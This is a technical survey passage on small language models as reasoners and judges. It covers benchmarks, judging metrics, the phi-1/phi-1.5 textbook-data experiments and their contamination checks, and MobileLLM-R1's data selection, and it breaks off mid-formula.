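# Small language models as reasoners and as judges of reasoning

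## Small models, reasoning tests and what a judge does

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It can produce an essay, a proof or a computer program by repeating this step, with each new token added to the text. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it uses to multiply and combine the signals passing through it. Training adjusts these numbers little by little. Current models have from a few hundred million to more than a trillion parameters, and a model's size usually refers to this count. Here, a small model is one with about three billion parameters or fewer.

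Until recently, few people expected small language models to solve problems that take several steps. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on grade-school word problems. Using an extrapolation they admitted was naive, they estimated that a model would need ten quadrillion parameters to score 80%. Models with three billion parameters, about three million times fewer, now score above 80% on the same test, and some score close to models many times larger on competition mathematics. Judging solutions is a different task from producing them, and small models that try it tend to accept most of the wrong ones.

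### Why the line sits near three billion

The reason is mostly memory. At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so three billion parameters take six gigabytes before the model processes any text. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, compare this with consumer hardware such as an iPhone 17 or an RTX 5060 graphics card, each of which has 8 GB. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B takes 6.4 GB, which leaves some room for the operating system and for the model's running record of the text so far. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B takes 8.1 GB, which is more than either device has.

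The line is less strict than this arithmetic suggests. At 8-bit precision Qwen3-4B shrinks to 4 GB and fits comfortably. Apple announced two on-device models in June 2026, and only one of them, with three billion parameters, is small by total parameter count. The other has 20 billion, almost seven times the line, but it keeps them in the phone's flash storage and uses only one to four billion at a time, so the number it loads into working memory is roughly at the line.

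Cost also favors small models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, says that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion. The savings add up for judges, because someone who grades tens of thousands of solutions pays for each one. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) give cost as a main reason for wanting small judges, along with privacy, since a judge that runs locally doesn't send data elsewhere.

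Published definitions of "small" vary. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes building a phone app around a small model, says such models typically have fewer than three billion parameters, but includes a 3.8-billion model among its examples. The survey *Small Language Models* (2024) covers 100 million to 5 billion, the NVIDIA paper counts most models under 10 billion as small, and Laddha and colleagues go up to 14 billion. In *JudgeBoard*, Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) also set the limit at 14 billion for their own experiments, yet write that models with fewer than three billion parameters reason well thanks to high-quality training data. One of the four works they cite for that sentence is the one they cite elsewhere for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. A claim that "small models can reason" or "small models can judge" therefore means little without a parameter count.

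### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. Developers choose the text, and some favour textbook-style data, which they select or generate because it explains a subject clearly, as a textbook with exercises does.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model to imitate worked examples, typically a question followed by a good answer. Much distillation is supervised fine-tuning on examples written by a stronger model, called the teacher. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, the smallest of which has 1.5 billion parameters, were trained this way on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. A distilled model's score therefore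 depends partly on its teacher.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a number or code with tests. It doesn't need worked solutions. The model tries each problem several times, the program checks each final answer, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed relative to those that failed. Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This would help explain why small models have made their most visible gains in mathematics and programming.

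Checking only the final answer does not detect errors in the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions this way to train a judge, and some that reached the right number through flawed reasoning were counted as correct. Reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers has the same problem. A model can get more answers right without becoming equally good at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning that happens to give the right answer.

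### What the tests ask

Six tests recur in the literature on small solvers.

- GSM8K has 8,500 arithmetic word problems of two to eight steps, about 1,000 of them set aside for testing. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. As *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) explains, each answer has a unique form after tidying, so a program can grade by exact match.
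- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong high-school students. A paper has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- HumanEval asks for 164 short Python functions, each from a written description, and runs tests on the code.
- LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records their dates, so that a tester can keep to those newer than the model.
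- GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Guessing among the four options earns 25%.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on a single try. Models pick their tokens partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next, and careful testers average over many runs. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, draw 64 answers to each problem, take the share that are right, and average those shares over the test. Averaging matters most for AIME, because the two exams in a year have only 30 problems in total and one lucky answer raises a run's score by more than three percentage points. Repeated runs reduce the noise from sampling, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

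Pass@1 is a much stricter measure than the share of problems a model solves at least once in many tries, and papers sometimes report both.

Multiple-choice scores also depend on how the tester reads off the answer. Sood and Savelka tested the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It scored 73% when they took the most probable answer letter as its answer, and 40% when they compared the probabilities of each option's full text.

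Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in the training data, which lets a model answer from memory. GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval have circulated online since 2021, and a filter that looks for exact matches will miss a paraphrase. The best defence is to test on new problems, which is why there is interest in the newest AIME exams and in LiveCodeBench, which records when each problem was released.

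### Solving and judging

A solver produces an answer. A judge decides whether an answer, or the reasoning behind it, is correct, or which of several answers is best. The same model can do either job with only a change of prompt.

One of the three sample problems Cobbe and colleagues print from GSM8K shows how much the form of judging matters. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. How many are left? They drink 22 of the 36, which leaves 14.

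A judge without a reference is given only the problem and a proposed solution. If the solution ends in 13, the judge has to count the sodas itself or find the faulty step. Bi and colleagues test judges this way, and anyone using a model on a problem with no known answer also has to work without a reference.

A judge with a reference also receives the answer listed as correct, as in the experiments of Laddha and colleagues. It then mostly compares two answers, which may take some care when one is a fraction and the other a decimal, but it doesn't have to solve the problem. If the reference is wrong, however, the judge's verdict can be wrong too. GSM8K's worked solution to the soda problem adds a stray 3 to the total and gives the answer as 11, so a judge that relied on it would reject the correct answer, 14. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems in GSM8K contain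 serious errors.

The remaining form is choosing among several answers. Given one solution that ends in the correct answer, 14, and another that ends in 13, the judge only has to prefer the first, and a random guess is right half the time. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that choosing is strictly easier than checking. Any judge that can check a single answer can choose by checking each option in turn, but being able to choose does not guarantee being able to check an answer on its own.

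Choosing is used in best-of-N, where the solver generates N answers and the user keeps the one that a judge scores highest. With 100 answers per problem, Cobbe and colleagues got about as much improvement from a trained judge as from making the solver 30 times larger. With a 6-billion-parameter model, the benefit peaked at around 400 answers and then declined, apparently because a larger set of answers is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the judge scores highly.

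Some judges, called step verifiers or process reward models, grade each step of a solution instead of giving one verdict on the whole.

### Why checking might be easier, and why it might not

The hope behind small judges is an old one, that checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this hope to psychologists' distinction between recalling a fact and recognising it, and to computer scientists' question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (the P versus NP question, where most expect the answer to be no).

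A small model can exploit the gap between checking an answer and finding one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. Finding one is hard in general, but checking one only requires confirming that each consecutive pair of points is linked. The experimenters trained judges from Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters, on pairs of valid and invalid routes. The judges learned to tell the two apart without learning to produce a valid route.

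Unlike a proposed Hamiltonian cycle, most answers to mathematics problems don't contain enough information to make them easy to check. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum often takes as much work as computing it. The check would be trivial with an answer key, which a judge without a reference doesn't have.

Models that judge a solution without a reference answer often solve the problem themselves and compare. Zhou and colleagues found this tendency when they tested 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o. On hard problems, judges had made a mistake in their own working in 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct solution. On problems of medium difficulty, a model's skill as a judge rose almost linearly with its skill as a solver, with a correlation above 0.9. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, also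 found that better solvers tended to be more accurate judges. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that Qwen models with half a billion parameters and Llama-2 with 7 billion could solve some of the problems, but almost no method of filtering their own answers helped them.

Size alone does not make a model a reliable judge. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of error, since weak solvers contradict themselves in their solutions while strong ones carry an early mistake through consistently. Wrong solutions are therefore hardest for a small judge to catch when the solver is strong.

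### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a solver gets 90 of 100 problems right. A judge that accepts every solution is then 90% accurate without checking any of them. This accuracy is the accept-all baseline, and it always equals the share of solutions that are correct. The judge's wrong-answer detection rate, the share of incorrect solutions it marks as incorrect, is zero.

Now take a judge that rejects 8 of the 10 wrong solutions, at the price of also rejecting 10 of the 90 right ones.

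| | Accepts everything | Rejects 8 of 10 wrong, 10 of 90 right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Wrong-answer detection rate | 0% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 84% |
| Share correct among accepted solutions | 90% | 98% |

The first judge has the higher accuracy but is useless. The detection rate can also mislead, since a judge that rejects everything scores 100% on it. Balanced accuracy guards against both problems by averaging the share of right solutions the judge accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. The last row is the one that matters to someone who has the solver try again until the judge accepts a solution. Lu and colleagues subtract the solver's own accuracy from the figure in that row and call the difference verifier gain, which is zero for the first judge and nearly 8 points for the second.

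Some encouraging results look weaker when compared with a judge that accepts everything. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models marked the individual steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. They consistently agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than they had got right as solvers, and the paper presents this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a judge that accepted every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the share of steps that were right, so the result shows only that the models did better than such a judge.

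## phi-1 and phi-1.5: training on textbook-style data

The claim that good training data can substitute for model size goes back mostly to work at Microsoft Research in 2023. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, June 2023) presented phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes short Python functions. It scored 50.6% on HumanEval and 55.5% on MBPP, both sets of basic Python problems. StarCoder, an open model twelve times larger, scored 33.6% and 52.7%, even though it was trained on a trillion tokens and phi-1's training set had only 7 billion. Phi-1's architecture and training method were ordinary for the time, so Gunasekar and colleagues credited the data, which they had selected or generated to be clear, self-contained and instructive.

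Developers at the time mostly planned around scaling laws, the observed patterns in how performance rises with parameters, data and computing power. If a small amount of the right text could replace a large amount of ordinary text, those patterns would limit small models much less. It is hard to draw that conclusion from phi-1, because its training exercises resembled the test and a stronger model wrote them.

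### Building phi-1

The raw material was 35 million Python files and StackOverflow posts, about 35 billion tokens. Gunasekar and colleagues read random samples and found much of it useless to a learner. Many files made no sense without other files, many only set constants or configured buttons, and the interesting algorithms were often in long, undocumented functions.

The phi-1 team asked GPT-4 to rate about 100,000 code samples by their educational value to a beginner. Rating the whole collection this way would have been expensive, so they used these ratings to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its input was each file's embedding, a list of numbers that an existing code model produces to summarise the text. They used the classifier to rate the whole collection and kept about 6 billion tokens. For example, it gave a high rating to a file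 that computes distances between vectors in a few documented functions, and a low rating to one that mostly assigns starting values for a text-editor plug-in.

Next, GPT-3.5 wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks, in which explanation alternates with code. A typical passage defines a singular matrix, gives a function that tests for one, and applies the function to an example. The main difficulty was making the text varied, because a language model given the same request many times tends to return the same few concepts with small differences, even when its settings are changed. An earlier project, TinyStories, had addressed this by requiring each generated children's story to include a few randomly chosen words. For the textbooks, Gunasekar and colleagues varied the topic and the intended audience.

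GPT-3.5 also generated about 880,000 exercises, totaling under 180 million tokens. Each is a Python function that begins with a docstring, a description of what the function should do, followed by code that does it. Constraints on the function names made the exercises varied.

Pretraining took under four days on eight GPUs and made about eight passes over the filtered code and textbooks, for a total of just over 50 billion tokens. The resulting model, phi-1-base, scored 29% on HumanEval. Seven more hours of fine-tuning on the exercises produced phi-1. Applying the same steps to a 350-million-parameter model showed what each kind of data added.

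| Training data | HumanEval, 350 million parameters | HumanEval, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.2% | |
| Filtered code | 17.7% | |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1% | 29% |
| The same, then exercises | 45% | 50.6% |

At 350 million parameters, the model solved nine more of HumanEval's 164 problems when its training data was filtered, four more when textbooks were added, and about forty more after training on the exercises. It then easily beat a model almost four times its size that had not yet been trained on the exercises. Despite the title "Textbooks Are All You Need", the textbooks added the least at this size. In phi-1 itself, the exercises account for about 22 of the 50.6 percentage points on HumanEval.

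The exercises have the same form as HumanEval's problems, so they may have taught the model to program or mainly prepared it for that benchmark. Gunasekar and colleagues argue that the benefit was broader, because after fine-tuning phi-1 also wrote better programs with Pygame and Tkinter, two libraries that the exercises don't use. They suggest that the exercises helped the model organise what it had already learned. Their evidence is a few programs printed side by side, which suggests a broader improvement but doesn't measure how general it was.

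*Textbooks Are All You Need* also acknowledges that phi-1 knows little beyond Python and that its performance drops sharply when a request contains grammatical mistakes. The paper reports a high error rate in the text GPT-3.5 generated for training, though the errors apparently did less harm than one would expect. It omits some details of how the data was generated, for commercial reasons, so outsiders could not rebuild the dataset and had to test the idea on imitations of it.

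### The check for overlap with HumanEval

The jump in phi-1's HumanEval score after fine-tuning on the exercises raised a suspicion of contamination, which Gunasekar and colleagues investigated more thoroughly than was usual. They first searched for 13-word sequences that appeared in both a HumanEval problem and an exercise. Four problems had such a match, and all four were false alarms. In one, both texts defined the frequency of an integer in the same words but asked for different things.

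Gunasekar and colleagues also commissioned fifty new problems from a team that had seen neither the exercises nor the final model. GPT-4 graded the solutions, giving partial credit. phi-1 got 52%, StarCoder 51% and the 350-million-parameter model 45%. They write that the models rank as they do on HumanEval and that phi-1 again scores significantly higher than StarCoder, but their figures support neither claim. The 350-million-parameter model was well ahead of StarCoder on HumanEval but behind it here. phi-1's lead over StarCoder fell from 17 points to one, and a one-point lead on fifty problems is negligible. Grades with partial credit and pass rates are different scales, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but the new problems give little reason to think that phi-1 was better at programming.

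The most informative check for contamination was to retrain phi-1 without the exercises that resembled HumanEval problems. Gunasekar and colleagues found these exercises by comparing embeddings, which catch similar meaning, and syntax trees, which catch similar structure even when variable names differ. They tried four similarity cutoffs, which removed between 42,500 and 354,000 (about 40%) of the 879,500 exercises. The retrained models scored between 45.1% and 50.6% on HumanEval, compared with 41.5% for StarCoder with a helpful prompt. Gunasekar and colleagues concluded that contamination does not explain phi-1's performance.

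They also split HumanEval by whether each problem had a close match among the original exercises. These are the results at the narrowest cutoff.

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1, retrained without the matches | StarCoder, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without one | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

On the 93 problems without a close match, phi-1 solved 25 and StarCoder solved 27. All of phi-1's lead comes from the 71 with one. The pattern holds at the broader cutoffs, where the two models stay within about two points of each other on the problems without a match.

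These results don't show that phi-1 simply memorised the answers. StarCoder also does much better on the 71 matched problems than on the rest, so they are probably easier, or at least more typical of what programmers write. Phi-1 kept most of its lead over StarCoder on them after retraining without the matches, but the lead shrinks as the pruning gets broader. At the broadest cutoff, the retrained model beats StarCoder by 3.6 points overall, or six problems.

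The exercises probably gave phi-1 concentrated practice at the kind of function HumanEval tests, which helped on closely related problems but not much beyond them. The gap of less than three points on MBPP fits this explanation. On problems unlike its exercises, phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, was about as good as a model with 15.5 billion. That is a smaller claim than the headline one, but still a striking result for 2023.

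### phi-1.5 and its comparison models

Three months later, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, kept phi-1's architecture and size and turned to common sense and general knowledge. They chose 20,000 topics, from science to daily activities, and had existing language models write about 20 billion tokens of textbook-style text on them, with samples of web text in the prompts for variety. They then added phi-1's training data, whose 6 billion tokens of filtered code were the only human-written part of the mixture. The resulting model, phi-1.5, trained for 150 billion tokens in all, so it saw the new text several times.

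Li and colleagues also trained two comparison models of the same size and architecture. They trained one only on web text and code that had passed a filter like phi-1's, and the other on roughly 40% filtered web text, 20% phi-1's code data and 40% new synthetic text.

| Test | Filtered web only | Web and synthetic | phi-1.5 | Llama 2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 60.4% | 74.0% | 73.4% | 69.1% |
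| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 32.9% | 44.9% | 44.4% | 43.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 47.8% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 57.1% |
| GSM8K | under 3% | 44.6% | 40.2% | 14.6% |
| HumanEval | 17.2% | 41.4% | 34.1% | 12.8% |

The phi-1.5 and mixed models answered GSM8K problems by writing a short program to compute each answer. GSM8K scores call for some caution, since outside tests suggest that some models have overfitted to the benchmark.

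The models share a size and an architecture, so the table nearly isolates the effect of the training text. Filtering alone had some benefit. On ARC-Challenge, the web-only model beat Falcon-RW, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that scored 28.2% after training on the full web collection, of which the filter had kept only 15%. The two were level on WinoGrande. Filtering did not improve arithmetic, and only the models trained with synthetic text made large gains in arithmetic and programming. Scores on HellaSwag, which depends more on exposure to a wide range of text, hardly changed.

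The mixed model trained for 300 billion tokens, twice as many as phi-1.5, so its advantage in programming may come from longer training as much as from web text.

A deeper limit is that the synthetic text differs from the filtered web text in several ways at once. It is clearer, contains exercises with answers, concentrates on topics the developers picked, and was written by stronger models. The experiment shows that the combination works, but not which of these differences are responsible. Li and colleagues suspect that the exercises explain why phi-1.5 can follow simple instructions without being trained to do so.

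Phi-2, from December 2023, has 2.7 billion parameters and is the last model in the line that counts as small. According to Microsoft's announcement, *Phi-2*, the developers used synthetic text and filtered web text and carried over what phi-1.5 had learned. They trained phi-2 on 1.4 trillion tokens, over nine times as many as phi-1.5, so the training was no longer small-scale. Microsoft claimed that phi-2 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in both programming and mathematics. The announcement's own table supports this for programming (53.7% against 38.3%) but not for mathematics, where Llama 2 leads on GSM8K by 64.1% to 61.1%. Microsoft acknowledged that public tests may leak into training data and said that phi-2 also beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on private tests. Unlike phi-1.5, phi-2 had no comparison model trained only on web text.

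### Good text or a strong teacher

Training on textbooks that GPT-3.5 wrote is a form of distillation. GPT-3.5 scored 47% on HumanEval, and its student phi-1 scored 50.6%. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that a student can beat its teacher on a narrow task, but the similar scores suggest that phi-1's knowledge may have come from GPT-3.5. If the synthetic text helped because a far larger model had put its knowledge into it, then data quality did not replace model size, because phi-1 still depended on a large model.

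This objection mostly doesn't apply to the filtering step, because people wrote the code and GPT-4 only rated it. Hugging Face applied the same method to web pages, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead of GPT-4 to rate their educational quality from 0 to 5. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on pages rated 4 or 5 averaged 11.8 points over twelve tests, against 8.8 for models trained on pages rated 0 or 1. (The scores are low because the models are small and were trained on only 21 billion tokens.) So selection works even when the teacher model writes none of the training data, and MobileLLM-R1 later used this approach with open data. In phi-1 and phi-1.5, however, selection accounted for the smaller part of the gain.

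The evidence on generated text comes from controlled studies published in 2025 and 2026. Many of them use Cosmopedia, an open collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories generated by the Mixtral model in imitation of the phi recipe. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the company DatologyAI, tests whether such text does more than condense what is already on the web. Its baseline, a 1-billion-parameter model trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text, averaged 45.5% over 14 tests. Replacing the second pass with Cosmopedia raised the average to 47.1%, while replacing it with plain summaries of the same web text, generated by an 8-billion-parameter model, raised it to 46.7%. A summary adds little that wasn't in the source, so three quarters of Cosmopedia's small gain may come from condensation. DatologyAI's own method scored 50.4%, but the company sells data curation and so has an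 interest in that result.

Textbook prose looks worse in other experiments. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters, some of them on textbook chapters written by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Models trained on textbooks alone did notably worse than models trained on unfiltered web text. For 1-billion-parameter models, a mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two thirds stayed behind. These results don't refute the phi papers, because Kang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary English text and left out code and mathematics, where phi-1.5 had gained most.

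The experiments at Hugging Face did use question-answering tests, including GSM8K, and they suggest that some formats of synthetic text may help more than textbook-style passages. Cosmopedia scored 10.3, below the best web collection at 13.8. Niklaus and colleagues then had a 1-billion-parameter model rewrite highly rated web pages in several formats, and trained on half rewrites and half original pages. Textbook-like passages gave 11.8, no better than the original pages alone, while mathematical word problems with worked solutions gave 15.3. Tables with a question attached, lists of questions and answers, and step-by-step tutorials all scored above 14.

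This agrees with the 350-million-parameter version of phi-1, where the exercises helped far more than the explanations. The same doubt applies to both results, because the tests ask questions, and a model that has read many questions with answers benefits from knowing the format as well as the content. Niklaus and colleagues raise this themselves, and report that the rewrites lowered scores on HellaSwag, which has no questions. Repeated runs varied by half a point at most, so chance doesn't explain the larger differences. Contamination doesn't seem to explain them either, because the rewritten text overlapped with the tests less often than its sources did.

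### Does the teacher need to be stronger?

In rewriting, a better teacher mostly does not produce better text, which is evidence against the teacher's knowledge driving the gains. Niklaus and colleagues tried versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters as the rewriter. The smallest was clearly too weak, but students trained on the 1-billion version's text scored 15.3, while those trained on the 27-billion version's text scored 14.8. Students of 2.9 and 6.2 billion parameters also showed no steady benefit from rewriters larger than 1 billion. Kang and colleagues found a higher threshold. An 8-billion Llama 3 was consistently better than a 3-billion one, but the 70-billion version was no better than the 8-billion and sometimes worse.

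Variety in the training data seems to matter more than the strength of the model that writes it, as it did for phi-1. Among rewriters with 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen3 followed instructions perfectly, but 7,619 of its 10,000 word problems opened in exactly the same way. SmolLM2, Hugging Face's own small model, was much less reliable, and only 68% of its problems in a sample of 1,000 had a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's output still averaged 16.6 points across four forms of rewriting, compared with 14.5 for those trained on Qwen3's. This may be partly because SmolLM2's own training included rewriting.

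Some experiments use no outside teacher. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a 3-billion-parameter model first learns from a fixed collection of documents, then learns to write one document given a related one. Its output is added to the collection, and pretraining starts again from scratch. With 10 billion tokens of real text, this raised average accuracy on six question-answering tests from 47.7% to 50.0%. Twenty times as much real text would have raised it to 53.2%, so the synthetic text supplied about 42% of that gain without adding new facts. However, 15% of the synthetic documents contained verifiable errors, compared with 2% of the real ones.

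Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with rewritten text in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They started from 5 billion tokens of educational web text, all dated before 2023 to exclude most text written by language models. The model that rewrote the text was the same size as the student and had trained on the same 5 billion tokens. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, adding the rewrites to the training data gave better results than the best run on the natural text alone.

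Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, rewarded a 1-billion-parameter rewriter for staying faithful to its source. For student models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters, training on the rewrites was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much real text as plain repetition was. This control is a little less effective at keeping out outside information, because the rewriter had already trained on other text and one of the faithfulness checks was trained on labels from Google's Gemini.

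So rewriting alone can make text more useful, even without a stronger model. This is good evidence for part of the phi argument, but these experiments measure prediction, common sense and general knowledge, while the main evidence for phi-1 and phi-1.5 comes from programming and arithmetic.

Another experiment by Roberts and colleagues suggests that the teacher's knowledge matters for those subjects. The rewriter was SmolLM2, which had been trained with about ten times the computing power of their largest run, on data that included curated collections of mathematics and code. The best share of rewrites in the student's training data levelled off at about a third for general web text but rose to 100% for mathematics and code. In their largest runs, with a 22-billion-parameter model, replacing all the natural text with rewrites cut the error in predicting mathematical answers from 1.33 to 0.80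 bits per byte and halved it for code. They argue that the educational web pages contained less good material on these subjects than SmolLM2's training data, so the student learned mathematics and code through the rewriter. One of the four rewriting styles was a mathematical exposition, so form may also have contributed.

GPT-3.5 could pass on more of its own knowledge than any of these rewriters, because it wrote its textbooks and exercises from a topic or a function name instead of a source page. None of the experiments above compares stronger and weaker teachers that write this way. Gunasekar and colleagues expected text from GPT-4 to be significantly better because it would contain fewer mistakes. A good part of phi-1 and phi-1.5's ability in programming and arithmetic probably came from their teachers, and clear, varied text with worked answers probably made the transfer unusually efficient.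 The gains from adding more such text eventually level off, near 300 billion tokens in the experiments on synthetic mathematics data in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025).

### Whether it matters that a textbook is a book

A textbook's chapters also come in order, with later ones building on earlier ones. The phi papers did not test whether this order helps. *Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, July 2026), a study from Tencent and Peking University, tested this while holding the teacher constant.

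They generated 686,000 textbooks on more than 15,000 disciplines, totaling 32 billion tokens. For each discipline, a program retrieved passages from a large collection of training text and grouped them into subtopics. A language model used these groups to plan a table of contents for one of four audiences and in one of four styles, and a check then rejected about 8% of the plans. Another model was given some of the retrieved passages and wrote the book section by section. A finished book is typically about 44,000 tokens long.

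The books went into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, where they made up 8% of a 200-billion-token mixture. Tao and colleagues trained five copies of one model that differed only in this 8%. The model has 30 billion parameters, well above the limit for a small model, though it uses 3 billion for any one token. The figures are averages over 28 tests.

| What filled the book portion | Average score |
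|---|---|
| Complete generated books | 55.90 |
| The same sections as separate documents | 54.88 |
| Sections from different books, joined to book length | 54.89 |
| Single retrieved documents, rewritten one by one | 54.73 |
| The original, human-written books | 54.81 |

The first two rows give the most useful comparison because they use the same words and the same teacher, and differ only in whether the model has access to earlier sections when it processes a later one. That access raised the score by 1.02 points. The third row shows that length alone did not improve it. Rewriting documents one at a time did no better than leaving the human books in place, a less favourable result for rewriting than with the smaller models.

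The gain was uneven across tests. GSM8K rose by 6.4 points and a stricter version of HumanEval by 5.2, which together make up 40% of the total improvement. MATH, LiveCodeBench and the broad knowledge test MMLU barely changed. The results came out in the same order with a different architecture, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scored 40.96 with complete books, 40.10 with the shuffled sections and 39.45 with human books.

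Tao and colleagues trained each version only once. Their statistical tests show that the improvement is spread over many benchmarks, but not that a second training run would reproduce it. Niklaus and colleagues saw only half a point of variation between runs, which is somewhat reassuring, but they used other benchmarks and mostly much smaller models. None of these studies trained a model with 3 billion parameters or fewer on complete books. A model that small may be less able to use something it read 30,000 tokens earlier.

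## MobileLLM-R1: choosing open data for models under one billion parameters

*MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) tests data selection much more openly than phi-1 did, and on smaller models. The team at Meta trained models of 140, 360 and 950 million parameters on public datasets, and the paper lists each dataset and its share of the training text.

The largest of the three solved 15.5% of the 30 AIME 2024 problems on a single try, averaged over 64 runs. OLMo-2, an open model with 1.48 billion parameters, scored 0.6%, and Hugging Face's SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion, scored 0.3%. Zhao and colleagues also report that their model matches or beats Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning tests after training on 4.2 trillion tokens, 11.7% of the 36 trillion used to pretrain Qwen3. That is still more than 80 times as many tokens as phi-1 processed.

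### Measuring what a dataset is worth

Zhao and colleagues estimated the value of the fourteen datasets in MobileLLM-R1's pretraining by measuring how well a model predicts sample text that demonstrates the abilities they wanted. Training a model on every combination of datasets and comparing test scores would be more direct, but it would take more than 16,000 models, and picking the winner by its scores would tailor the data to those tests.

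They took these samples from the training datasets themselves. A classifier discarded everything without a high educational rating. A language model then judged whether each remaining example belonged in a collection for testing reasoning, and they kept the 10% of each dataset with the highest probability of a yes. They used further prompts to select examples of code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then removed near-duplicates. This left about 10,000 examples per dataset, which they pooled into three probe sets, one for each ability.

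Zhao and colleagues measured each dataset's value by its effect on the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the actual text. They trained one model on seven core datasets together, then trained others from scratch, each without one of the datasets. A dataset's value for mathematics, for example, is the loss on the mathematics probe after training without it minus the loss after training with it. All datasets contributed tokens at the same rate, so that the largest wouldn't score highest just because of its size.

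Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, hurt results most on all three probes, including code and mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that broad web text connects the specialised subjects. The code collection StarCoder helped with mathematics as well as code, and it helped mathematics more than OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, helped code. Wikipedia contributed little to either. Each run took only about 50 GPU-hours, less than 0.2% of the pretraining time, so the ranking might change over trillions of tokens.

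### From influence to mixing ratios

Removing whole datasets shows which ones matter but not how much of each to use. For that, Zhao and colleagues estimated the influence of individual training examples on the probes. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means a helpful example, the influence of a training example $x$ on a probe example $p$ is

$$I(x, p) = \nabla L(p)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

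Here $\nabla L(x)$ is the gradient, a list of how much the loss on $x$ changes as each parameter changes. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves around the model's current parameters. The score is positive when a training step that lowers the loss on $x$ also lowers it on $p$. Zhao and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign, which would make helpful examples negative, but they keep the examples with positive scores. Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is impractical for a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, so they used an approximation from their earlier work.

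They trained a separate model on each of the three subjects and calculated influence at ten points during each model's training, with more weight on the later points. Adding up all these scores gives an example's joint influence, $I_{\text{joint}}$. A page about the physics of bridges might earn some of its score from mathematics and some from general knowledge. A dataset $g$ then gets the weight

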